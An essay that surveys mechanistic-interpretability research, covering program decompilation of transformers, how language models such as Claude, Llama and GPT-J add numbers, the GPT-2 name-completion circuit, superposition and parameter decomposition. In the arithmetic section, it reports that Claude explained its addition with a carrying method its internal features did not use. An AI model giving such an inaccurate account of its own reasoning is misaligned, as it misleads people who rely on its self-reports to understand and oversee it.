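Huang and colleagues think their failures reveal something about the networks. A network that breaks down on longer inputs may rely on heuristics, as language models seem to when they add numbers, in which case there may be no short program to find. Some of their evidence supports this. Most of the failed networks needed a large share of their connections even when the researchers kept the original layer normalisation.

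C-RASP cannot describe the language of strings that end in a 0 followed only by 2s, and transformers have trouble learning it perfectly. The network for this language scored 100% on the longest inputs, but the method failed to decompile it. The researchers suspect that their test strings were too easy. If so, the failed decompilation was better evidence than the test score that the network had not fully learned the language.

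Other failures look more like limits of the method. It decompiled the networks for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep, but not the one for three, even though that network had a perfect score at every length. Three levels of brackets are unlikely to need something unlike a program when two and four do not. More likely, that network happened to learn a solution that relies partly on layer normalisation.

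In a further experiment, the researchers took six networks that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens and poor on the longest ones. Normally, a program would have to reproduce a network's behaviour on long inputs too, including its errors. When the researchers required a match only up to 50 tokens, they could decompile three of the six networks, which showed that these three had a compact way of doing the task within that range. For the other three, the match stayed close to zero, which suggests a more complicated mechanism even where the answers are right.

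The failure to find a program is therefore fairly weak evidence that none exists, because the search covers only one language and one treatment of layer normalisation. The studies of modular multiplication showed that a poor choice of description can hide a pattern. A short program can also hide a pattern. For example, Nanda's network written in D-RASP would probably be a few lines of attention and one feed-forward operation, with most of the trigonometry inside that operation.

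### Programs and circuits

Most researchers who study transformers look for circuits instead of programs. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is enough to perform a task. Researchers usually find one by testing the network on inputs that share a template, such as sentences with the names always in the same positions, so the circuit applies to those positions. In the copying task, the number to write next may be anywhere in the list, so a circuit would need a connection from every position to the output. The program replaces these connections with one instruction to find the position where the previous token matches.

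Huang and colleagues stress two advantages of programs. A program treats positions as variables, so the same lines apply to a list of 5 numbers and a list of 50. It also states what operation each part performs, whereas a circuit shows only which parts matter. This addresses the complaint by Vilas and colleagues that researchers often locate a component without finding out what it does. But the operations that the library did not replace explain a part only to the extent that someone can interpret them.

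Programs can also show that networks with different circuits work the same way. Ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter had seven different sets of connections after pruning, but all ten translated into the same program. A D-RASP program leaves out which layer or head does a job, much as Block's analysis of the refrigerator factory leaves out whether the workers are human.

However, a program can apply to longer inputs than its network can handle. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes that generalisation in experiments is only partial, for instance from 50 tokens to 150 or from 40 to 500, and that performance always declines eventually. One reason may be that networks calculate with limited precision. When the task is to find the most frequent letter, a lead of one occurrence makes two letters' shares differ by 1/100 in a string of 100 tokens but by only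 1/10,000 in a string of 10,000. The researchers checked that the program matched the network only up to 150 tokens, so the claim that a program covers every length describes the program better than the network.

### Transformers built to be readable

Some researchers avoid the search by changing the transformer before training it. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen designed a modified transformer that learns from examples in the usual way and then converts automatically into a readable program. *Weights to Code* (2026), by Zhang, Bi and colleagues, describes a "Discrete Transformer" with a similar aim. During training, it gradually shifts from blending options to choosing one, which keeps it from storing several things on top of one another. These networks are easier to read by design, so they give less evidence about what ordinary transformers learn.

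A readable program can still be wrong, but its mistakes are easier to find. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) examined programs of this kind on nine tasks and found counterexamples even for some that had perfect scores on sampled tests. One program correctly counted seven occurrences of a symbol but gave the wrong answer because seven was not among its possible outputs, which someone who saw only the answer might have mistaken for a counting error.

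### Looking for programs in language models

Huang and colleagues doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, which has to learn grammar, facts and much else from varied text, but they think models may contain short programs for particular tasks. Their copying program is some evidence for this, because it works the same way as induction heads, which other researchers had already found in real language models. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves the token that came after it.

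Hayes, Li and Andreas (*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, 2026) tried to describe the attention heads of language models one at a time. They gave a language model a summary of where each head reads and asked it to write Python programs that would predict this from the text alone. Fewer than 1,000 programs covered the heads of GPT-2, TinyLlama and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. On simple stories, the median overlap between the predicted and actual attention patterns was as high as 70%. When they replaced a quarter of the heads with programs, the models' perplexity, which measures how badly they predict text, rose by as little as 16% on average. The programs predict where a head reads but not what the rest of the model does with the information, so they supply some of the subfunctions but little of their organisation.

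*Latent Assembly* (2026) looks for the organisation of one small task. A language model sees a table of records and has to give, say, the second field of the last record. A programmer would first select the record and then load the field. With two possible records and four fields, there are eight combinations, and the researchers recorded the model's internal state for each. If the model keeps the two choices separate, each state should be roughly a sum:

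state ≈ average + effect of the record + effect of the field

The researchers removed the labels from the eight states and tried all 840 ways of arranging them in a two-by-four grid. In the Qwen model, the best arrangement left 3.5% of the variation unexplained, compared with 16.5% for the next best, and it put all eight states in their correct places. The model therefore represents the record and the field separately, as the two-step program would. But the paper notes that this alone does not establish what role either plays in the computation.

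## How language models add two numbers

Language models learn addition from ordinary text. Programmers already have a good analysis of addition, so researchers who look inside a model know at least one method they might find.

### The school method

To add 36 and 59 on paper, a child starts with the ones. 6 + 9 is 15, so the child writes 5 and carries 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 is 9, and the answer is 95. In general, let aₖ and bₖ be the digits in column k, counting from the right, and let cₖ be the carry into that column. The digit of the answer, sₖ, and the next carry are:

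sₖ = (aₖ + bₖ + cₖ) mod 10

cₖ₊₁ = 1 if aₖ + bₖ + cₖ is 10 or more, otherwise 0

This is a good functional analysis. A person only has to know the sums of single digits, and the organisation of the steps lets them add numbers of any length. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) gives the subfunctions names such as "make carry" and "use carry", and applies them to small transformers trained on addition. The transformers learned the digits on the left more slowly because they depend on carries from the right.

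The school method adds columns from right to left, which suits a language model badly because the model writes its answer from left to right. 4567 + 5432 is 9999, but 4567 + 5433 is 10000, so the first digit can depend on the last column. Many models also treat any number up to 999 as a single token, so they have to produce an answer in that range all at once.

### Two paths to 95

Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and the main experiments on addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to many other tasks. Both papers describe the model's activity using features, which are units in a simplified copy of the model that often respond to something a person can recognise.

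One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates another for sums near 92. A separate path works out the last digit. A feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activates features for sums ending in 5. The paths then combine, and the number ending in 5 that lies closest to 92 is 95. (The full account also has a path of intermediate precision.)

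The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in the child's table of single-digit sums. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such entries. A feature adds an effect f(a) from one number to an effect g(b) from the other, and in the simplest case it is active when the total is positive. If a single feature detected every sum of 5, it would be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so f(1) + g(4) and f(2) + g(3) would both be positive. The same four effects make up f(1) + g(3) and f(2) + g(4), so at least one of those totals would also be positive, and the feature would respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 as well. The model therefore needs an intermediate step that recognises particular pairs.

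To test the account, the researchers reversed the activity of some features in the original model. When they reversed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the ones digit was what 9 + 9 would give. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for a final 9 should have led to 92, but the model answered 91, so the account does not predict every detail. Reversing the features for rough size disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path.

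The feature for 6 and 9 also helps with tasks that do not look like addition. It is active when Claude predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Like an adder in the MOS 6502, the feature contributes to many capacities, and a researcher who tested only citations might have labelled it a citation feature.

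Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the same features were active as before, and there was no separate carrying step. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a different process. Claude's answer is like a code comment copied from another program. The model does look up 6 and 9 together, but the rest of the answer is wrong.

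### The replacement model and its errors

The features come from a second network that the researchers trained to imitate parts of Claude. They did not use Claude's own units because many of these respond to several unrelated things. The imitation, called a cross-layer transcoder, has features at every layer. Each feature reads the shared lists of numbers at its own layer and helps to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward networks at that layer and all later ones. If yₗ is the real output at layer l and ŷₗ is the imitation, training tries to minimise:

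Σ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + a penalty for active features

The penalty makes the results easier to read. The version for Claude had 30 million features, but only about 235 were active at a typical token.

The researchers build a replacement model by substituting the features for the original model's feed-forward networks. To study a particular prompt, they add corrections that make the replacement model's outputs match the original's exactly. They then trace which features influence which others, remove the weaker connections, and group similar features by hand.

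The imitation differs a good deal from the original. For Claude, the average error was 21.7% on a normalised scale. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original only half the time, on a test that left out the easiest predictions. The corrections make up the difference, but nobody can interpret them. The method also copies where each attention head attends without explaining why. Lindsey and colleagues say that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

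A replacement model can also reach the right output through steps that the original model doesn't use. When Ameisen's team made the same change in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but increasingly different after that. The LessWrong post *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a small artificial network with a known design. The transcoder sometimes turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps, and the penalty for active features encouraged this. The account of 36 + 59 may therefore make Claude's organisation look simpler than it is. The experiments on the original model support the separation of the two paths, but they are weaker evidence about how many steps each path takes.

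### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the original units of four language models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models short addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, such as "226 − 68 =", and used interchange interventions to find which parts affected the models' answers.

In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the feed-forward networks in the later half produce the answer. Each operation needed only about 200 units per layer (1.5%), or about 3,200 over 16 layers. The researchers plotted when each unit was active and found simple patterns, which they call heuristics. For example, one unit responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that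 range.

Several heuristics together can find an answer that none of them finds alone. Suppose that for 226 − 68, one unit boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts even numbers, a third boosts numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and a fourth boosts results from 140 to 160. Then 158 is the only number that all four boost. The real models combine many more units, with different strengths.

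Nikankin's team assigned a unit to a heuristic if the problems that most activated the unit overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the heuristic should cover. Of the 3,200 units, 91% matched at least one heuristic. The team then disabled all the units for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that heuristic covered, and by less on other problems. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that earlier ablations of arithmetic units also left many other abilities comparatively unaffected.

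The analysis partly explains the model's mistakes. On the problems the model got wrong, the relevant units together gave the correct answer slightly less support than on the problems it got right, even though there were more of these units on average. The researchers had expected the model to fail on problems that few heuristics covered.

They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised list of answers. In Pythia, the bag formed gradually during training, and they found no sign that it had replaced an earlier method. They acknowledge that people chose the types of heuristic, so they may have missed other patterns.

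### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%.

The models represent a number roughly as a position along a line together with positions on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The researchers call this shape a generalised helix. As in the network that Nanda's team studied, adding angles on a circle adds the numbers. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

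| Circle repeats every | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | Sums at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 and 195 |

The position along the line separates 95 from 195. On the largest circle, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a slight error could turn 95 into 94. The smaller circles help because they space neighbouring numbers further apart, by 36° on the circle of ten.

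Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix by replacing the activations for a number with the nearest point on the fitted helix. In GPT-J, inserting the original activations into a run on a different problem raised the correct answer's score by up to 8.34. Inserting the helix version raised it by up to 7.21, while a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by at most 3.09. They also found a helix for the sum itself in GPT-J's later layers. Feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 mostly build this helix, and those in layers 19 to 27 mostly turn it into an answer.

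"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" describes the method as the clock algorithm, but its experiments did not find the step in which the model combines the helices for two numbers into one. That step distinguishes the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, and networks that use only the clock algorithm seem to be rare, even among small ones. There is strong evidence that the model represents numbers as helices, but the evidence that it adds them with the clock algorithm is mostly that a helix for the sum appears.

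### Whether the accounts conflict

The range of operations studied explains some of the disagreement. Nikankin's team studied all four arithmetic operations, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix was a less complete description when the task was to multiply by 1.5 or divide by 5. Both teams examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the disagreement does not come from studying different models.

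Much of the remaining difference between the accounts comes from describing the model at different levels. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how the model represents numbers, and Nikankin's team describe which problems activate each unit. Suppose a unit's input rises and falls in a wave that repeats every ten numbers, and the unit is active only near the top of the wave. It might respond to sums ending in 4, 5 or 6. Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that it reads the circle of ten, Nikankin's team would say that it implements a heuristic about the last digit, and both would be right. Ameisen and colleagues similarly see their two paths as rough and precise versions of the calculation on the helix, although some of their features, such as one for sums beginning with 9, do not fit a wave description.

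Whether the units work together in an organised way is still a factual question. Nikankin's team classified units one by one and tested their combined effect, but this does not rule out organisation among them. Ameisen's team traced the connections between features and found that simple heuristics about the inputs feed into more precise ones about the sum. They called the result a "graph of heuristics".

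Models can also use different methods even when they represent numbers similarly. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found wave patterns in the number representations of many language models, but the models could differ fundamentally in how they organised this information. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that a combination of heuristics was the best of several explanations of how models compare quantities, but noted that heuristics and exact calculation may coexist in one model.

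### Digits and carries

Some experiments have found something closer to the school method. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for units in Llama 3 and Olmo 2 that respond to the ones, tens or hundreds column. These models read a three-digit number as a single token, so their input does not separate the digits.

The researchers ran a model on 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activations of its ones-column units with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the model handles each column separately, the answer should become 573. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, these swaps gave exactly the predicted answer 51% of the time for the ones column, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were lower in the 70-billion-parameter model. The groups of units for the columns were also large, together containing about 60% of the units in the relevant layers.

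Baeumel's team then tried swaps that should produce a carry. Swapping in the ones column from 347 + 415 = 762 should change an answer of 578 to 582 if the swap also transfers the carry, and to 572 if it does not. They tried this only on the smaller Llama model, which favoured 572. Its carry therefore seems to come from somewhere else. The team also looked at some of the most selective units and found familiar heuristics in the groups where one would expect them. A unit for even results was in the ones group, and a unit for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. They suggest that the heuristics may be parts of the column circuits, though this was a small, informal check.

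However, the digit columns are not fully independent. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) changed single digits of an answer by shifting the activations at the last position. A shift that turned 423 into 453 generally failed on answers with a different hundreds digit, unless Yan first rotated the shift to suit that digit. A program that handled each column separately would store the tens digit the same way whatever the hundreds digit was.

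Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied the carry directly in Qwen3-4B, a newer model that writes one digit at a time. They gave it sums of three ten-digit numbers. Their hypothesis is that the model estimates how much the columns to the right contribute and then rounds down. If r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column, r₂ the sum in the one after that, and so on, the contribution is:

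Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

For 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the ones digits to 11, so they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 to the hundreds column, and the carry is 1. A slightly inaccurate estimate of 1.51 would still give the right carry, but an estimate of 0.98 could easily come out above 1 and give a carry of 1 instead of 0. Wen and colleagues fitted the size of this error to the model's mistakes and got a standard deviation of about 0.05. By their formula, a contribution of 0.98 leads to a wrong carry about a third of the time.

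The mistakes did cluster where Φ was close to a whole number. This evidence is especially useful because it does not depend on a mapping from activations to variables. Sutter, Yao and colleagues relied on such a mapping to find a carry in Llama 3.1 8B that the model hardly seemed to use. Like the timing of Cummins' two multiplying machines, the mistakes are evidence of how the answer is computed.

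Larger models make similar mistakes. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models of 2025 on long additions. Most errors came from misaligning the numbers or mishandling a close carry, where the digits in a column add up to 9 or 10. These two kinds made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Mistakes on close carries were largely consistent with a fixed chance of error, p, on each one. A model would then get a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if p were 2%, it would get a sum with 20 close carries right about 67% of the time.

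*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned to explicitly represent the carry into each column when trained on multiplication in a suitable format. The paper suggests that large language models lack a systematic carry because their training data did not require them to learn one.

### How much the organisation explains

The bag of heuristics does badly on Cummins' third measure, the sophistication of the organisation. Its units are simple, but their organisation consists mostly of adding up their effects, much as the sounds of the circulatory system add up to a hum. To explain why a model answers 158, we have to list the units that favour 158. Another problem will have a different list, and no short rule explains why both lists lead to correct answers, whereas a few rules explain every answer the school method produces.

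The account of Claude's two paths is a better explanation. One path estimates the sum and the other finds its last digit, and neither could give the answer alone. Combining them works in general because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, no other number with the right last digit is that close to the estimate. This also shows how the model can do without a separate carry. For 36 + 59, adding the tens digits without a carry would give 85, but an estimate of 92 is closer to 95.

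The two paths, one estimating the sum and the other correcting the last digit, are a real functional analysis. Few programmers would write a program this way, because a computer can add exactly and the extra steps would be unnecessary. The method makes more sense for a network that has to produce the whole answer at once from many imprecise signals.

The analysis is still modest, because the subfunctions are not very different from the task and are organised simply, as a few paths that meet. Estimating a sum and finding its last digit are both kinds of addition. The analysis explains more than dividing Nanda's network into frequencies, where each part did the same job as the whole network, but less reliably. However, many overlapping features for different ranges produce the estimate, and at that level the explanation is again a long list.

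### Explaining the training instead

Perhaps we should expect no more than a long list. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. People understand that code well and teach it to students, but they understand far less about the trained network. Lillicrap and Kording argue that a trained network may have no compact description beyond its architecture and the way it learned. They conjecture that the same may be true of brains.

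They propose a demanding test for a better language for describing networks. It should let someone write high-level code for a network that recognises images or plays Go, without training the network. Astra's Breakout network passes a small version of this test, but Astra's network for handwritten digits fails it, as it was right only half the time.

*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) gives two reasons to keep looking for a shorter description. First, only certain sets of weights let a network perform well, so those sets may have something in common that can be described briefly. Second, the training recipe is less compact than it seems, because it includes the data, which for an image classifier means every training photograph.

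The training recipe may explain why a language model came to add at all, just as natural selection may explain why animals have hearts. But the same recipe also produced the model's grammar and its knowledge of capital cities, so it cannot explain why reversing one group of features turns 95 into 98, or why errors cluster around close carries. The partial analyses explain both, at least roughly. Lillicrap and Kording may be right that no short description covers everything a trained network does, but useful descriptions of particular capacities are still possible.

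Addition is an unusually easy capacity to describe because researchers can check a feature on every problem, whereas nobody can list all the cases for most of what a language model does. Ameisen's team plotted each feature over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found from the plots that they had mislabelled several features when they relied on examples from ordinary text. For instance, they had taken the feature for 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5.

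## Finding the parts of a language model: completing a name in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied one small skill of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Nobody can list every sentence that a language model might have to complete, so the researchers generated thousands from a few templates. They believed this was the largest attempt so far to explain, from input to output, something a language model had learned from ordinary text.

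GPT-2 gives every possible next token a score. If one token's score is d higher than another's, the model gives it eᵈ times the probability. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name scored 3.56 higher than the wrong name on average, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of the sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy on the task, probably because it also counts an answer as wrong when some other word scores higher than both names.

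### Noticing, suppressing and copying

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 of them do most of the work. In their account, the model notices that "John" occurs twice, suppresses "John", and copies the name that remains. These are the main groups of heads:

| Step | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the repeated name | Duplicate token heads | Second "John" | Find the first "John" and record its position |
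| | Previous token heads | "went" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| | Induction heads | Second "John" | Find "went" by that record, and so locate the first "John" |
| Suppress it | S-inhibition heads | Final "to" | Read the record at the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Copy the remaining name | Name mover heads | Final "to" | Read from "Mary" and raise its score |

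The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject of the last clause, which is John.

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the answer. To test each head, they replaced its output with the output it produces on a sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". This method, which they called path patching, is an interchange intervention restricted so that the replacement can affect the final scores directly but not through other heads. Without the restriction, a head that affects the scores only through other heads would look the same as one that affects them directly.

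Three late heads directly raise the right name's score. They gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average, and the more attention they gave a name, the more they raised its score. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it read only from a given name. That name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The ablations of single transistors in the microprocessor did not produce a tested account like this of what a part does.

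Wang's team then patched the paths into the name movers and found four heads that control where the name movers attend. When the team replaced the output of these four heads on those paths, the name movers attended more to the first "John".

The four heads could be passing on the name "John" or the place where it first occurred. To find out which, the researchers changed one kind of information at a time in the output of the earlier heads that detect the repetition. Patching the S-inhibition heads themselves reduced the right name's lead. Changing only the position produced at least 88% of that reduction, and changing only the name produced less than 8%. So the earlier heads mostly pass on a pointer, much as the table in Parnas' keyword index records where a shift starts instead of copying its text.

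Normally, an induction head at the second "John" would help to predict "went", because "went" followed "John" earlier. In the name task, the useful part of its output is the position. Both descriptions are correct under Cummins' definition, since each belongs to an analysis of a different capacity. But a researcher who knew only the usual description would probably have misread the circuit.

This functional analysis is better organised than the heuristics for arithmetic. The order of the steps matters because each one changes what the next one reads. Spotting a repetition is also quite a different kind of task from deciding who received a drink.

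### Backup heads and opposing heads

The researchers then disabled all three name movers at once. The right name's lead fell by only 5%, though the model should have lost most of its ability to name Mary if the account were complete. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers called the eight most influential of these "backup name movers."

Before the ablation, four of these eight heads closely resembled name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model can compensate for the ablation because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. They did not test this explanation.

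Cummins' example of the two kidneys covers only part of the problem, because a second kidney does the same job all along, while some of the backup heads change what they do once the name movers are removed. After an ablation, the researcher is therefore studying a network that works differently from the one they set out to explain.

Two more heads read from names as the name movers do, but lower the score of whatever name they read, including the correct one. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily. A programmer would find these heads hard to justify if the only goal were to name the right person, but GPT-2 was trained to predict all kinds of text.

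The account also doesn't explain what the feed-forward networks contribute, though the circuit keeps them all running. Disabling any one of those after the first layer did little harm, but disabling all of those together destroyed the skill.

### Scoring the circuit

To test their account, Wang and colleagues disabled every head outside the circuit and measured the right name's average lead over the wrong one. They call the circuit faithful if this lead is close to the whole model's. The circuit's lead was 3.10 and the model's was 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance by this measure. The loss is larger in terms of likelihood, since a lead of 3.10 makes the right name about 22 times as likely as the wrong one, while a lead of 3.56 makes it about 35 times as likely.

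A high score of this kind does not show that a circuit is complete. Suppose a model has two identical sub-circuits and gives the right answer if either works. One of them alone would be perfectly faithful, yet it is only half the explanation. The researchers therefore also removed the same set of heads, K, from the circuit and from the model, and compared the results:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

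If the circuit contains everything relevant, this difference should stay small for every K. It stayed small when they chose K at random or removed a whole group of heads. But a search for the most damaging sets turned up some with a difference of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole lead. These sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

The researchers also tried a simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the two heads that oppose the answer. Its gap was only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the full circuit, probably because it left out the opposing heads. But it did clearly worse when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups, which showed that it was less complete.

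The circuit's score of 87% also depends on how the heads outside it are disabled. Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the head's average output. Wang's team instead replaced the output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three different names. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved some of the relevant information, because each of them repeats a name and a duplicate token head's average output would still have signalled a repetition.

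*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes another way such a test can mislead. If one part outside the circuit adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, switching off both leaves the score unchanged, while switching off either one alone changes it by 5. A test that switches off everything outside the circuit at once will miss both parts.

The best evidence for the name circuit may be a prediction about new sentences. If the model relies on repetition to choose between the names, it should make more mistakes when both are repeated. Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary having a good day to the middle of the story, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the addition. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was only 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this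 test without knowing the circuit. They also can't fully explain the result, because some heads read from the extra "Mary" in a way that their analysis does not cover.

### Why a head or a neuron may be the wrong part

Some of these difficulties may come from the choice of parts. The designers of GPT-2 small fixed the number of heads at 12 per layer before training began. Nothing in training assigns one subfunction to each head, so several heads can share a subfunction and one head can contribute to many.

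The same goes for neurons, the units of the feed-forward networks. One neuron in an image classifier responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that in language models the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding".

The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more things than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of activation. For example, two neurons can store three features, A, B and C, as

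A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later part of the network checks for a feature by multiplying each activation by the corresponding one of that feature's two numbers and adding the results. If only A is present, the check for A gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, which a unit that discards negative values turns into 0. This works as long as the features rarely occur together. If A and B are both present, the checks for them give only 0.5 each. The first neuron helps represent all three features, so a list of what affects it would look jumbled.

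If networks store information this way, researchers have to find the features before they can explain how a network works. For Claude, researchers did this by training replacement models, which are readable imitations that may work differently from the original. Two other approaches work more directly with the weights.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Bushnaq and colleagues divide the weights themselves, a method known as parameter decomposition. They write each matrix of weights as a sum of very simple matrices, each of which reads one pattern of activation and writes one pattern. A small example is

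```
[ 3  1 ]   [ 2  2 ]   [  1  -1 ]
[ 1  3 ] = [ 2  2 ] + [ -1   1 ]
```

The first matrix on the right responds only to the sum of the two inputs, and the second only to their difference. On the input (1, 1), the whole matrix gives (4, 4) and the second part contributes nothing, so we can remove that part without changing the result. On (1, −1), we can remove the first part instead. Neither part belongs to a single input or output unit, so someone who looked at one unit at a time would miss them.

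There are many ways to write a matrix as such a sum, and the method chooses one by training. A separate network estimates how important each part is on a given input, from 0 to 1. Training aims to make as few parts important as possible while keeping the model's output nearly the same when any combination of the unimportant parts is wholly or partly removed. There are far too many combinations to test them all, so the method tests random ones, along with ones that a search procedure picks to change the output as much as possible. This guards against the two parts that cancel out, because removing only one of them would change the output.

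The researchers applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. This produced about 10,000 working parts, of which 205 on average are needed at each position in a text. Many of the parts are active on recognisable kinds of text. Parts in the attention layers typically span several heads. One pair of parts, for instance, detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers used their understanding of the parts to edit the weights by hand, changing how the model predicts words about emotions.

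How well the parts reproduce the model depends heavily on what happens to the unimportant ones. The researchers measured this partly by asking how far through its own training the original model had reached the same loss:

| Parts kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the small remainder the parts leave over | 2.72 | 82.4% |
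| Important parts in full, others weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

These rows describe the same division of the same model. The choice of scale also matters, because a rise in loss from 2.71 to 3.02 looks small, while falling back to 8% of the training looks severe. Wang's 87% might have varied as much if the team had tried as many ways of disabling heads.

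The search for damaging combinations is a harsher test. After 20 steps of searching, the altered model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of difference between predictions. After 160 steps, they differed by 25.3. A model that treated all 50,277 tokens as equally likely would differ from the original by at most about 10.8. Bushnaq and colleagues write that their decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" to searches this long, but they doubt that a good explanation has to hold for every possible combination.

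The method has other limitations. Some of its parts seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was positive or negative. Its advantage over readable imitations disappeared when the researchers trained both for the same objective, although it still did better on tests it had not been trained for. Nobody has made it work well on a large model. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports that in models with more than four layers, the parts are uninterpretable and editing them works poorly.

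### Training a network with few connections

Researchers can also simplify the network before explaining it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily distribute a computation across many others.

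The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it while everything else was fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well. Disabling just the circuit ruined performance on the task.

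In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has two steps:

1. One neuron becomes active at either kind of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

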